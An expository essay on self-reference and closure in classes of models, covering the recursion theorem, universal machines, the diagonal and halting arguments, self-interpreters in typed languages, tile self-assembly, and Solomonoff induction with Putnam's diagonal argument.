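# Can a class of models contain accurate models of every member, including itself?

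## What it means for a class of models to contain its own members

A model of something is accurate when it gives right answers about that thing. Most models, such as an astronomer's equations for the planets, never have to describe other models. But a program that plays poker against other programs faces opponents of its own kind, and anyone who forecasts a financial market is partly forecasting what other forecasters will do. A class of models is a set of programs, predictors or agents considered together, such as all computer programs. The class has closure if every member has an accurate model somewhere in the class. This includes the members that do the modelling, and most of the difficulty comes from that requirement.

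Logicians were proving theorems about programs that refer to themselves by the 1930s. Game theorists took up a version of the question in the 1990s by asking how players could learn to predict opponents who were learning to predict them. AI researchers now study it too. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider agents that learn alongside other learning agents, so each agent's forecast of the others has to account for their forecasts of it.

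### Running, predicting and learning

The Turing machine, the standard idealization of a computer, has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, and the table determines what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and whether it stops. Whatever a laptop can compute, some Turing machine can compute, so for theoretical purposes "Turing machine" and "program" mean the same thing. Two facts about programs matter for closure. A program is a finite text, so one program can take another as its input, and a program may run forever without producing an answer.

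"Accurate model" can mean several things. One is a program that reproduces another program's steps in order, as an emulator does with an old video game. If the original never stops, the copy never stops either, and it is still a perfect copy.

Predicting a program's output requires more than running the program, because the model must be guaranteed to give an answer. A running program might never give one, and after a million steps without output, someone running it cannot in general tell whether the answer will come at the next step or never.

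Learning is a different kind of task because the learner does not have the program's text. It sees the program's behaviour so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. To succeed, its probabilities must become accurate as it observes more.

A claim of closure means little unless it specifies one of these grades. The class of all programs, for instance, is closed for running but not for predicting. The diagonal argument proves that it is not closed for predicting by constructing a program that consults its supposed model and does the opposite of what the model predicts.

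### Two programs that try to outguess each other

The game of matching pennies shows how prediction can fail between equals. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two Turing machines that play this game with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. The machines are deterministic, so each one plays either heads or tails with certainty.

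Suppose both machines predict each other correctly and both play to win. If their choices match, the second machine predicted the first one's move and should have picked the other side. If their choices differ, the first machine should have switched. Either case contradicts the assumption, so at least one machine mispredicts or fails to answer.

The obvious method of prediction, in which each machine has the other's code and runs it, fails in the second way. The second machine's code begins by running the first's, which begins by running the second's, and so on, so neither simulation ever reaches a move. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore as saying that a universal machine can predict its opponents, but not perfectly while also taking part in the game.

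Two deterministic players cannot both predict each other correctly and act on those predictions, but the class of programs can still contain accurate models of each player. An opponent that always plays heads is perfectly predictable, and a third program with both players' code can run them and, if they halt, report both moves.

Classical game theory resolves this difficulty by letting players randomize. If each plays heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies, each a best response to the others). Each player can then correctly predict that the opponent will play heads with probability 1/2, but can't exploit that prediction. For programs to arrive at such probabilities by reasoning about each other, they also need reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that use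 the same device.

### Whether an agent can fit inside its own head

The set-up of that game seems suspicious because each machine has the complete text of the other, which would seem to include the complete text of the first, and so on without end. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant raise a well-known, more general objection about an agent that is part of the world it has to model. An exact model of that world would contain an exact model of the agent, which would take up as much room as the agent does. "An agent can't fit inside its own head," they write. If this objection settled the question, closure would fail because of size alone, and no diagonal argument would be needed.

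For the text of a program, the objection is wrong. The standard counterexample is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. At first a quine looks impossible. As *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) has it, a program of the form "print Q" is longer than Q, so it does not print all of itself; a quine has to hold a compressed version of its text and expand it on the way out. In the language Python two lines are enough:

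```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with `%r` marking the gap where the template itself belongs. The second line puts a quoted copy of the template into the gap and prints the result, which is exactly these same two lines. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` comes out as a single `%`. The program stores only part of its text and produces the rest by applying that part to itself.

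Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 makes this trick fully general. Let g be any program that takes two inputs, a program text x and some data y. Then there is a program e that behaves, on every y, exactly as g does on e and y. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) has a good word for g, a "blueprint" for what to do with one's own code. The proof is short:

1. Given a two-input program p and a text x, write fix(p, x) for the one-input program that runs p with its first input set to x. Producing this text is a mechanical edit.
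2. Write a program D that takes x and y, works out the text fix(x, x), and runs g on that text and y. Call the text of D itself d.
3. Let e be fix(d, d). To run e on y is to run D on d and y. D works out fix(d, d), which is e, and then runs g on e and y.

Here d corresponds to the Python template, and fix(d, d) is the template with itself in the gap. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* give the usual summary, that every Turing machine can obtain its own description.

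Equivalently, any computable way of editing all programs leaves at least one program computing the same function as before. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives an example that might seem surprising but is easy to prove.

Suppose all programs are numbered in a list, and the change replaces each program with the next one. The replacement always has a different number, but for at least one program it computes the same function.

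The recursion theorem also applies to the two players of matching pennies. A single program can implement both, with a switch set to "first" or "second". The program can obtain its own text, and setting the switch in that text to either position gives the code of one of the players, so each player has the code of both. Demski and Garrabrant use quining in the same way elsewhere in their survey, to let an agent and its universe refer to each other.

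Their objection still holds only for the running state, meaning everything in a machine's memory at a given moment. Say a machine has 1,000 bits of memory and sets aside 900 of them for a description of its own state. There are 2^1000 possible states and only 2^900 possible descriptions, so at most one state in 2^100 can contain an exact description of itself. Compression does not change this limit. It only affects which states can contain their own descriptions, perhaps those in which most of the memory is blank, and a designer might arrange for the machine to be in one of them when it matters. But no machine can keep an exact record of its state, whatever that state is, and have memory left over for anything else.

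Having a program's code is also not enough to know what the program will do. A program that runs its own code to find out its output starts a copy that does the same, and so on without end. This is the loop from matching pennies with only one player. *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web version of one part of the survey, acknowledges that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still work out the consequences only very roughly. So the right model may well fit inside the agent, but getting answers out of it is harder.

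### What it takes to learn a member from its behaviour

A learner without the code needs a list of hypotheses about what it is watching. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every finite history of observations. The learner also needs a prior, a positive weight for each hypothesis, chosen before any data come in, with the weights adding up to at most 1. A Bayesian mixture is the weighted average. In the notation of Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, the mixture ξ gives a history x the probability

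ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

where μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the hypotheses and w(1), w(2) and so on their weights. Take two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 1/4 and that it does so with probability 3/4, each with weight 1/2. The mixture starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2. After one head the second hypothesis has three times the weight of the first, and the probability of another head rises to 5/8.

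Every term in the sum is zero or more, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term w(i)μᵢ(x). This property, called dominance, means that the mixture gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction, w(i), of the probability that μᵢ gives it. Nearly all the good properties of Bayesian mixtures follow from this simple inequality.

Suppose we score forecasts by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened loses −log₂ p bits, which is 0 bits for p = 1, 1 bit for p = 1/2, and 2 bits for p = 1/4. Losses over successive rounds add up to −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole history. By dominance, the mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i), where w(i) is the hypothesis's prior weight. For a prior weight of 1/1024, this is 10 bits in total, however long the history. The bound holds on every history, whether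 or not the hypothesis is true.

Realizability is the assumption that the true process is one of the hypotheses. When it holds, the 10 bits measure the distance to the truth instead of only the distance to one hypothesis among many. Suppose the data repeat some ten-bit pattern forever, and the learner gives each of the 1,024 possible patterns the same weight. In each of the first ten rounds, half of the remaining patterns have a 0 next and half have a 1, so the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to each and loses one bit. After that only one pattern remains and the mixture loses nothing more, so its total loss is exactly 10 bits. A learner that kept assigning probability 1/2 would have lost 1,000 bits after 1,000 rounds.

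Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a companion bound for deterministic processes. The probabilities that the mixture puts on symbols that do not occur, summed over all time, total at most ln(1/w), or about 6.9 for a weight of 1/1024. In the pattern example, the total is 5. When the true process is random, ln(1/w) also bounds the expected total of a squared distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. A sum of infinitely many non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the predictions converge to the truth with probability 1.

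These bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. If two hypotheses agree on the first million symbols and then differ, the learner cannot tell them apart before that point, so some of the 10 bits of error may occur very late.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general convergence theorem in 1962. Its condition, absolute continuity, is weaker than dominance. It requires only that any event to which the learner gives probability zero also has true probability zero. Under that condition, with true probability 1, the learner's probabilities for the entire future, not only for the next symbol, approach the true ones, and the largest disagreement about any future event goes to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a modern proof. (Sterkenburg and QuantEcon both use "dominate" for this weaker condition too.) Without the condition, learning can fail completely. If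 a learner is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 1/4, when the truth is 3/4, it will give probability zero to the true long-run frequency of heads no matter how many flips it sees.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. A learner who spreads its prior smoothly over all possible biases gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, so the theorem does not cover a coin with that bias. QuantEcon simulates two such learners, whose first forecasts of heads are 0.11 and 0.89. Both converge on 0.65, but their largest disagreement about the future falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 flips.

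Realizability is at worst an optimistic assumption when a learner is predicting a coin, but it can be inconsistent when the learner is predicting other learners, because what they do depends on what they expect. In game theory, this is called the grain of truth problem.

Closure for learning requires that some member of the class dominate every member. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, look for a class of strategies that has such a member. The class of two coins has none, because neither coin dominates the other. Their mixture is outside the class, since its forecast moves from 1/2 to 5/8 after a single head, while each coin has a fixed bias. Adding the mixture repairs this class, because the mixture dominates both coins and, trivially, itself. We cannot add the mixture to a class that a rule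 fixes in advance, such as the class of all computable predictors, so there the mixture has to satisfy the rule itself.

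## Universal machines and the diagonal argument

Every program is an accurate model of itself, since running it reproduces its own steps. Closure for running would therefore be trivial if a different model were allowed for each program. The hard part is finding a universal element, a single member that can imitate every member. Alan Turing described one for programs in 1936.

### How one machine runs every other

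A universal Turing machine takes as input a number i that identifies a program and the data x for that program to work on. This number, called an index, has to encode the program's whole text. *System T of Higher-Order Recursion*, a textbook chapter, does this simply by numbering the operations of the language and giving the number 2^m × 3^a × 5^b to an expression that applies operation m to parts with numbers a and b. For example, operation 4 applied to parts numbered 1 and 2 becomes 2^4 × 3^1 × 5^2 = 1,200, and the prime factors of 1,200 give back all three numbers. An index that doesn't decode to a valid program can stand for a program that never halts.

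The universal machine decodes i and writes three things on its tape: the program's rule table, a copy of the program's tape with a mark at the symbol being read, and a label for the program's current state. It then repeatedly looks up the rule for the current state and marked symbol, changes the symbol, moves the mark and updates the state. When the rule is to stop, the universal machine stops, and the copied tape holds the output.

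A bigger program takes up more tape, but the universal machine's rule table stays the same. So the universal machine is also a program with an index, say u. Given u as the program and the pair (i, x) as data, it simulates itself running program i on x. This produces the same result as running program i on x directly, but more slowly.

A program may fail to halt on some inputs, and the function it computes is undefined there. A function that some program computes is called partial computable, and it is total if it is defined on every input. The universal machine computes a partial function U with U(i, x) = φᵢ(x), where φᵢ is the function that program i computes. The equals sign means that both sides have the same value or both are undefined.

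### The diagonal argument

It would be more useful to have an interpreter that always answers. It could not do so for programs that run forever, so consider only the total computable functions and suppose that they have a universal element of their own. This would be a total computable function f such that every total computable function appears as f(i, ·) for some index i. Its values fill a table with one row for each index. The table might begin like this:

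| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(0, x) | **7** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| f(1, x) | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| f(2, x) | 0 | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| f(3, x) | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** |

Now define g(x) = f(x, x) + 1. This function goes down the diagonal and adds 1 to each entry, so it begins 8, 2, 5, 9. It differs from row 0 at x = 0, from row 1 at x = 1, and so on down the table. In full:

1. f halts on every pair of inputs, so g halts on every x. To compute g(x), run f on (x, x) and add 1.
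2. So g is a total computable function, and it has a row in the table. Call its index k, so that f(k, x) = g(x) for every x.
3. In particular, f(k, k) = g(k).
4. By the definition of g, however, g(k) = f(k, k) + 1.
5. So g(k) = g(k) + 1, which is true of no number. There is no such f.

Adding g to the table as a new row does not help, because the new table has its own diagonal. Sterkenburg points out that no program can list the total computable functions, since anyone with such a list could use it to build f. The argument hardly depends on Turing machines, and Ding and Zhang (2024) note in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that it covers any smaller class of total computable functions in which one can write steps like "+1".

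### Why the same construction is harmless for partial functions

The universal machine U looks like the kind of f that the proof rules out. We can replace f with U, so that g(x) = U(x, x) + 1, and repeat the proof.

1. This line fails. U may run forever on (x, x), and then g never gets as far as adding 1. So g may have gaps.
2. g is still a partial computable function, and the table of all programs has a row for it, with index k.
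3. U(k, k) = g(k) still holds, in the sense that both sides give the same number or neither gives any.
4. g(k) = U(k, k) + 1 still holds in the same sense.
5. If g(k) were a number, it would equal itself plus 1. So g(k) is not a number, which means that program k never halts on input k.

The diagonal argument no longer produces a contradiction, only the fact that program k never halts on input k. To find its output, the program runs its own code on the same input, and that run does the same, so no run ever reaches the step that adds 1. The class of all programs contains a program that can run every member, including itself, but only because programs in the class are not guaranteed to give an answer.

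A halting test cannot restore the guarantee, because no program h can take i and x and always report correctly whether program i halts on x. Suppose h existed, and define g(x) to be U(x, x) + 1 when h reports that program x halts on x, and 0 otherwise. Then g halts on every input. If k is the index of g, h must report that program k halts on k, so g(k) = U(k, k) + 1 = g(k) + 1, which is again a contradiction. The class of all programs therefore does not have closure for predicting.

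The MIT lecture slides *Oracles and Self-Reference* reach the same result through Kleene's recursion theorem. If H could predict whether programs accept their inputs, a program B could obtain its own text, run H on it, and do the opposite of what H predicts. The slides call this a formalization of "free will" paradoxes.

If H always answers, B always halts, so anyone can still find out what B does by running it. A second predictor could store the right answer for B in a table, but it would fail on a different program, the one built from its own text. For every program that halts, some predictor can predict it, but the theorem rules out a single predictor for all of them.

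### Two programs that run each other

In matching pennies, two players who simulated each other never reached a move. The same happens to any two programs that each run the other to the end before answering, however they use the result, because each would have to take more steps than the other to finish.

Suppose program A halts after a steps. A must finish running B before it can answer, so B also halts, after some number of steps b. Reproducing b steps takes A at least b steps, and answering takes at least one more, so a is greater than b. But B runs A in the same way, so b is also greater than a. This is a contradiction, so neither program halts.

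Two programs that simulate each other can run forever even if neither is contrary. Suppose that A and B are each written to copy the other's choice, and each simulates the other to find it. Correct predictions exist, since both could consistently play heads or both play tails, whereas the diagonal argument relies on a program for which no prediction could be right. But simulation cannot find these predictions, because each run has to finish before the other. If B answers without running A, both halt. In a larger group, any circle of programs in which each waits for the next will hang.

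### A halting oracle moves the problem up one level

Suppose programs could use an oracle, an imagined device that determines in one step whether any given program i halts on input x. A program with this oracle can predict every ordinary program. It uses the oracle to check whether the program halts, then runs it if it does and reports that there will be no output if it doesn't.

But programs that use the oracle form a new class, and the oracle's answers cover only ordinary programs. MIT's slides use the name SUPERHALT for the problem of deciding whether a program with the halting oracle halts. Suppose that H is such a program and solves SUPERHALT. Let D be the program that takes a program text X, runs H to determine whether X halts on X, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. D needs the oracle only to run H, so D belongs to the class that H is supposed to handle.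 When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly if H's answer is that it does not.

An oracle for SUPERHALT creates a stronger class of machines with its own halting problem, which no machine in that class can solve, and the same happens with each stronger oracle. Every level still has a universal machine, which runs any program of that level and passes the program's queries to the oracle. Each class therefore contains a machine that can run every program in the class, but no machine that can predict whether each of those programs will halt.

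*Rogers's generalized machines* (Lubarsky, 2015) describes a theory of machines with an oracle that can be asked about programs that use the same oracle. Lubarsky developed the theory with Ackerman and Freer, and later found much the same definition in Hartley Rogers's classic textbook. A question to the oracle has an answer only if every chain of questions within questions ends, so a program that asks whether it will itself halt, and then does the opposite, gets no answer. *A Turing machine model for Kleene Type 2 recursion* (2026) calls this freezing.

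These machines are still very powerful. According to *Feedback computability on Cantor space* (2017), they can decide exactly the hyperarithmetic sets, which include every set decidable at any finite level of the oracle hierarchy and many others. But here too, a class whose members can make queries about each other contains some members whose queries get no answer.

### Languages in which every program halts

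Some programming languages use types to guarantee that every program halts. Types are labels, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", that a checker verifies before the program runs. One such language is System T, which Kurt Gödel introduced in 1958. It has numbers, functions and one kind of loop, whose number of rounds is fixed before it starts. System T can still compute Ackermann's function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 2) is about 2^65,536.

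System T, however, cannot interpret itself. *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* proves this with the diagonal argument. If System T could interpret itself, one could write a program in it that applies program x to x and adds 1. Given its own index, this program would have to return a number equal to its own successor, which is impossible. The chapter calls the choice between termination and universality an "inescapable trade-off". Other languages can interpret System T.

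Greg Brown (2024), in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, constructed a System T program that takes the code of any System T program and a budget of steps, and returns the code of the final value if the budget is large enough. If System T could also compute a sufficient budget from the code, the two programs together would make an interpreter for System T within System T, which the diagonal argument rules out. So a System T program can carry out the computation of any other when given enough steps, but none can compute a sufficient number of steps for every program.

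Most people who thought about it took the no-interpreter theorem to hold for every language of this kind. Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, then produced a self-interpreter for F-omega, a richer typed language in which programs can take types as inputs and every program still halts. (This Brown is Matt Brown.)

The kind of interpreter matters, and Brown and Palsberg built an unquoter rather than a reducer. Érdi (2015), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, a talk about their paper, explains the difference with a sum. An unquoter turns the text "3 + 5" into the expression 3 + 5, which the language then evaluates as usual, while a reducer turns the text "3 + 5" into the text "8".

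An F-omega program runs by applying functions to arguments. The simplest way to store the program as data is to put a placeholder m in front of every function that has an argument, so that "double 4" becomes "(m double) 4". The program can't run while m is unknown. To run it, the interpreter replaces m with the function that returns its input unchanged, which restores the original program.

The diagonal argument does not apply to F-omega because the expression it needs, the diagonal program applied to its own code, does not type-check. The diagonal program would take a code x, unquote it, apply the resulting function to x itself, and change the result. In F-omega the type of a code depends on the type of the program it encodes, so x would need a type that fits both as the code of a function and as that function's input. Verkleij (2021), in *A Study In Meta*, explains that if the diagonal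 program applied to its own code did type-check, it would halt like every other F-omega program, and its final value would lead to the usual contradiction. The argument therefore proves that this expression is not an F-omega program, whereas for Turing machines it proved that a certain program never halts.

How much this achieves is disputed. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) found that Brown and Palsberg's conditions are so loose that practically any total language with numbers and pairs can meet them, even System T. In his construction, a program's code is a pair containing the program's number and an object of the program's own type, which the interpreter returns. Bauer acknowledges that he abused the definition and that the F-omega interpreter has a good structure that his lacks. For instance, the more elaborate F-omega codes also let a program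 measure the size of the program it is given.

Brown and Palsberg (2017), in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, moved on to self-evaluators, which take a program's code to the code of its value, as Érdi's reducer does. This definition is stricter, but it can also be met trivially. Verkleij makes each code a pair of the program's ordinary code and the code of its final value, so the evaluator only has to copy the second half. All the evaluation happens when someone translates the program into its code, and neither definition requires the language itself to be able to do that translation.

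The old theorem and the new interpreters are compatible because the theorem assumes that all codes are numbers. Verkleij, extending a proof by Bauer, shows that this assumption rules out the interpreters. If all codes share a single type, even a weak interpreter would give every function a fixed point, an input that the function returns unchanged. Adding 1 has no fixed point, so a language with numbers in which every program halts has no interpreter whose codes all share a single type.

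Ding and Zhang consider an interpreter for F-omega that receives any program as a number, checks the types itself, and returns an error value if the check fails, which is roughly how real interpreters work. They show that the diagonal argument again rules out such an interpreter within F-omega if the language also has a way to join the codes of a function and its argument. I would therefore not read too much into the name "self-interpreter", because the F-omega self-interpreter depends on someone outside the language having checked and labelled each program first.

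### Tiles that simulate other tiles

In all these cases, a diagonal program marks the limit. Closure can also fail for more ordinary reasons, as models of self-assembly show.

Erik Winfree introduced the abstract Tile Assembly Model in 1998 to describe, in simplified form, how pieces of DNA assemble themselves. A system consists of a finite set of square tile types, a starting piece called the seed, and a whole number called the temperature. Each side of a tile has a glue with a certain strength. A tile sticks to the growing assembly if the strengths of its matching glues add up to at least the temperature.

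*Intrinsic universality and the computational power of self-assembly* (2013) explains that for a universal tile set, running another system means reproducing its geometry and order of growth, not just computing the same answer. A k × k block of tiles represents each tile of the original system, the seed encodes which system to simulate, and every sequence of tile placements in the original has a matching sequence of blocks. A tile set may simulate a whole class from outside, but *The Rhythm of the Tiles* (2026) counts it as intrinsically universal for the class only if the simulating systems are themselves members. This stronger condition is closure for running, with a universal element.

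In *Intrinsic Universality in Self-Assembly* (2010), Doty, Lutz and colleagues first built such a tile set for systems in which tiles bind with exactly the strength they need and glues never mismatch. The simulating system was itself one of the systems the tile set could simulate. In *The tile assembly model is intrinsically universal* (2011), Doty and colleagues removed the restriction by building one tile set that, at temperature 2, simulates every system in the model, whatever that system's temperature.

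The two-handed model changes one rule by allowing two large assemblies that have grown separately to stick together if the glues along their meeting edges are strong enough in total. Demaine, Patitz and colleagues (2013) proved in *The two-handed tile assembly model is not intrinsically universal* that no tile set simulates every system of this kind.

The proof relies on counting ladders. It starts with a system at temperature 2 that builds half-ladders, which are tall columns with two rungs sticking out at any two of h positions. Each rung ends in a glue of strength 1, so a left half and a right half stick together only if both pairs of rungs meet. The proof then assumes a simulator that works at temperature 1, where a single bond of strength 1 is enough to hold pieces together.

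With h = 1,000, there are 499,500 different left halves, but the one bond that holds each to its partner has only 1,000 possible positions, so at least 500 left halves must share a position. The simulator has finitely many tile types and blocks of a fixed size, so it can build the end of a rung in only a fixed number of ways, however tall the ladder. If h is large enough, two different left halves will have the bond in the same position, with exactly the same tiles there. The partner of the first will then also stick to the second. In the original system, that partner and the second left half have only one rung in common, which is too weak to hold them together.

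The same counting argument applies to any simulator at a lower temperature than its target. Raising the simulator's temperature helps only up to a point. If the strongest glue in its tile set has strength g, a four-sided tile can bind with strength at most 4g, so no tile can attach at temperature 4g + 1 or above. The tile set therefore cannot simulate a target system at temperature 4g + 1, because its tiles bind too easily at any lower temperature and don't bind at all at that temperature or above.

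This proof has no diagonal step in which a system consults its simulator and does the opposite. Computing power is not the obstacle either, because Demaine and colleagues mention three-dimensional systems at temperature 1 that can carry out any computation and still cannot simulate the ordinary tile model. *The non-cooperative tile assembly model is not intrinsically universal* (2017) shows that temperature-1 systems in the plane have no universal tile set even for their own class.

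For each fixed temperature of 2 or more, Demaine and colleagues also construct a tile set that simulates every two-handed system at that temperature. No single tile set simulates the full class, because systems in the class can require any number of bonds to act together, while each tile set has a strongest glue.

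## Universal predictors and why they fall outside the class they predict

A universal machine imitates a program after reading its text, whereas a universal predictor would have to learn any program from its output alone, one bit at a time. Ray Solomonoff proposed such predictors in 1964, and the approach is now called Solomonoff induction. His predictors learn every computable pattern, but no program can compute their forecasts, so they fall outside the class of predictors that a computer could run.

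### A mixture of all computable hypotheses

A probability measure μ on infinite bit sequences gives every finite string x a probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), since a sequence that begins with x must continue with a 0 or a 1. After x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is μ(x1)/μ(x). The measure is computable if a program can calculate μ(x) to any precision. For example, the measure for a fair coin is computable and gives every string of t bits probability 2^−t. So is the measure that puts all the probability on the binary digits of π.

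Each computable measure has a program, so all of them fit in one infinite list, and each can have a positive prior weight. The Bayesian mixture over the list dominates every measure on it. Its forecasts therefore converge to the truth with probability 1 on any computable process, and its total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits.

Sterkenburg distinguishes two readings of this result. If the measures are hypotheses about the world, the mixture is reliable only if the world is computable. He quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not under the computability restrictions that statisticians are. If the measures are instead rival prediction methods, the mixture does nearly as well as any programmable method on any data, without any assumption about nature. But if only programs count as methods, the mixture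 should be a program too, which is the closure requirement applied to learning.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted an inductive logic that would fix how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that such a logic would amount to a design for a learning machine. He proved that no such machine can both be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, the two conditions he set for a good one.

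In its modern form the proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence against it. At each step, run the predictor on the bits so far, and let the next bit be one to which it gives probability at most 0.5. At least one of the two bits always qualifies. Take Laplace's rule of succession, which after n bits containing k ones gives another 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), and let the next bit be 1 whenever the two are tied:

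| Round | Forecast for a 1 | Next bit | Probability it had | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1.22 |

The sequence is just 101010…, but Laplace's rule has lost 7.1 bits on it after six rounds and will lose at least one more in every later round. The procedure that generates the sequence would lose nothing as a predictor, because it computes each bit in advance. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same construction would then produce a more complicated sequence on which that predictor fails.

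(A program that knows the probabilities only approximately can't always tell 0.5 from slightly more. It can still find a bit with probability below 0.51, which costs the predictor at least 0.97 bits per round, so the argument survives.)

If the mixture over all computable measures were computable, its contrary sequence would be computable too. The measure that puts probability 1 on that sequence would then be in the mixture, with a weight of, say, 2^−40. Dominance would limit the mixture's loss on the sequence to 40 bits, however long the sequence ran. But the sequence is constructed so that the mixture loses at least one bit per round, and so at least 41 bits in the first 41 rounds. Every positive weight leads to the same contradiction, so the mixture is not computable, and no computable predictor dominates all the others.

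One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. This avoids the proof by shrinking the class. Putnam thought this restriction too severe, because existing scientific methods can establish the prime-number law and a reconstruction of them should be able to as well.

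Putnam also thought that scientists could escape his proof by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg argues, building on Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, that this method does not escape the proof, because it needs a supply of hypotheses and no program can supply all the computable ones and nothing else. Given such a supply from outside, a Bayesian mixture would also succeed.

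### Levels of computability

"Not computable" covers quantities that are much further out of reach than others. Three levels matter here:

| Level | What a program can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable (Δ₁) | The value to any requested precision | The chance of ten heads in a row |
| Lower semicomputable (Σ₁) | Lower bounds that rise towards the value, with no indication of how far they have to go | The chance that a universal machine halts when its input is coin flips |
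| Limit-computable (Δ₂) | Guesses that converge to the value but may move up or down, with no indication of how close they are | The ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers |

They are the bottom of the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies questions by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. "Is there a step at which this program halts?" needs one quantifier. "For every input, is there a step at which this program halts?" needs two and is harder. The levels correspond to a series of increasingly strong halting oracles. With the first, which decides ordinary halting, a program can compute exactly the limit-computable quantities.

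*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal predictor is useless unless it is limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate one that is not.

### The repair by Solomonoff and Levin

The class of total functions has no universal element, but the larger class that also includes functions undefined on some inputs does. Solomonoff's other proposals, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, similarly extend the class of probability distributions so that it has a universal element.

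A machine reads random bits and prints output bits that it can never erase. On some inputs, it prints a few bits and then nothing more, though it keeps running. The probability ν(x) that its output begins with x is therefore a semimeasure, which means that ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x). The difference is the probability that the machine prints x and then nothing more.

Solomonoff's prior M comes from a universal machine of this kind. M(x) is the sum of 2^−length over the programs that make the machine print x, where length counts only the bits the machine has read by the time it has printed x. Suppose a 3-bit program prints 0101… forever and a 5-bit program prints 01 and then gets stuck. They contribute 1/8 and 1/32 to M(01). The first program also contributes 1/8 to M(010), but the second contributes nothing to M(010) or M(011).

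M is lower semicomputable, because a program can run all programs in parallel and add each one's share when it finishes printing x. M is also a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. The machines that approximate these semimeasures from below can be listed, so one program can raise the lower bounds for all of them together, and the weighted sum of those bounds is a rising lower bound on the mixture. The mixture therefore belongs to the class and dominates every member, including itself.

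Putnam's construction does not work on M because it needs a bit with probability at most 0.5. Finding one requires an upper bound, and M provides only lower bounds. This depends on the leak, because without one the probabilities of all strings of a given length would add up to 1. Once their lower bounds added up to 0.99, none could be off by more than 0.01, so the measure would be computable.

### The forecasts are harder to compute than the prior

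M's forecast for a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program can compute lower bounds on both numbers that rise toward their true values, but the ratio of these bounds can move in either direction. If the current bounds are 0.06 and 0.10, the estimated forecast is 0.6. If the bound on M(x) then reaches 0.15, the estimate falls to 0.4, and it may rise again later. The estimates converge, so the forecast is limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approach it from below. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof, a variant of Putnam's, which starts by assuming that the forecasts are lower semicomputable.

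1. M learns every computable sequence, including one that consists only of 1s. After enough 1s, its forecast for another 1 exceeds 0.5.
2. A program could detect this, because the lower bound would eventually pass 0.5. The program checks longer and longer runs of 1s in parallel until it finds such a point, and puts a 0 there.
3. It continues with 1s until it finds the next such point, puts another 0 there, and so on. Each search ends, because a sequence with only 1s from some point on is computable.
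4. The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives more than 0.5 to the wrong bit infinitely often. This contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence.

One could widen the class to include all limit-computable predictors. M's forecasts would then belong to the class, but they would no longer be universal for it. With a halting oracle, one can compute any limit-computable predictor's forecasts and choose the less likely bit each time. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, so some predictor in the class predicts the sequence perfectly. Sterkenburg shows that the two diagonal proofs, given stronger oracles, rule out a universal predictor at every level of the hierarchy.

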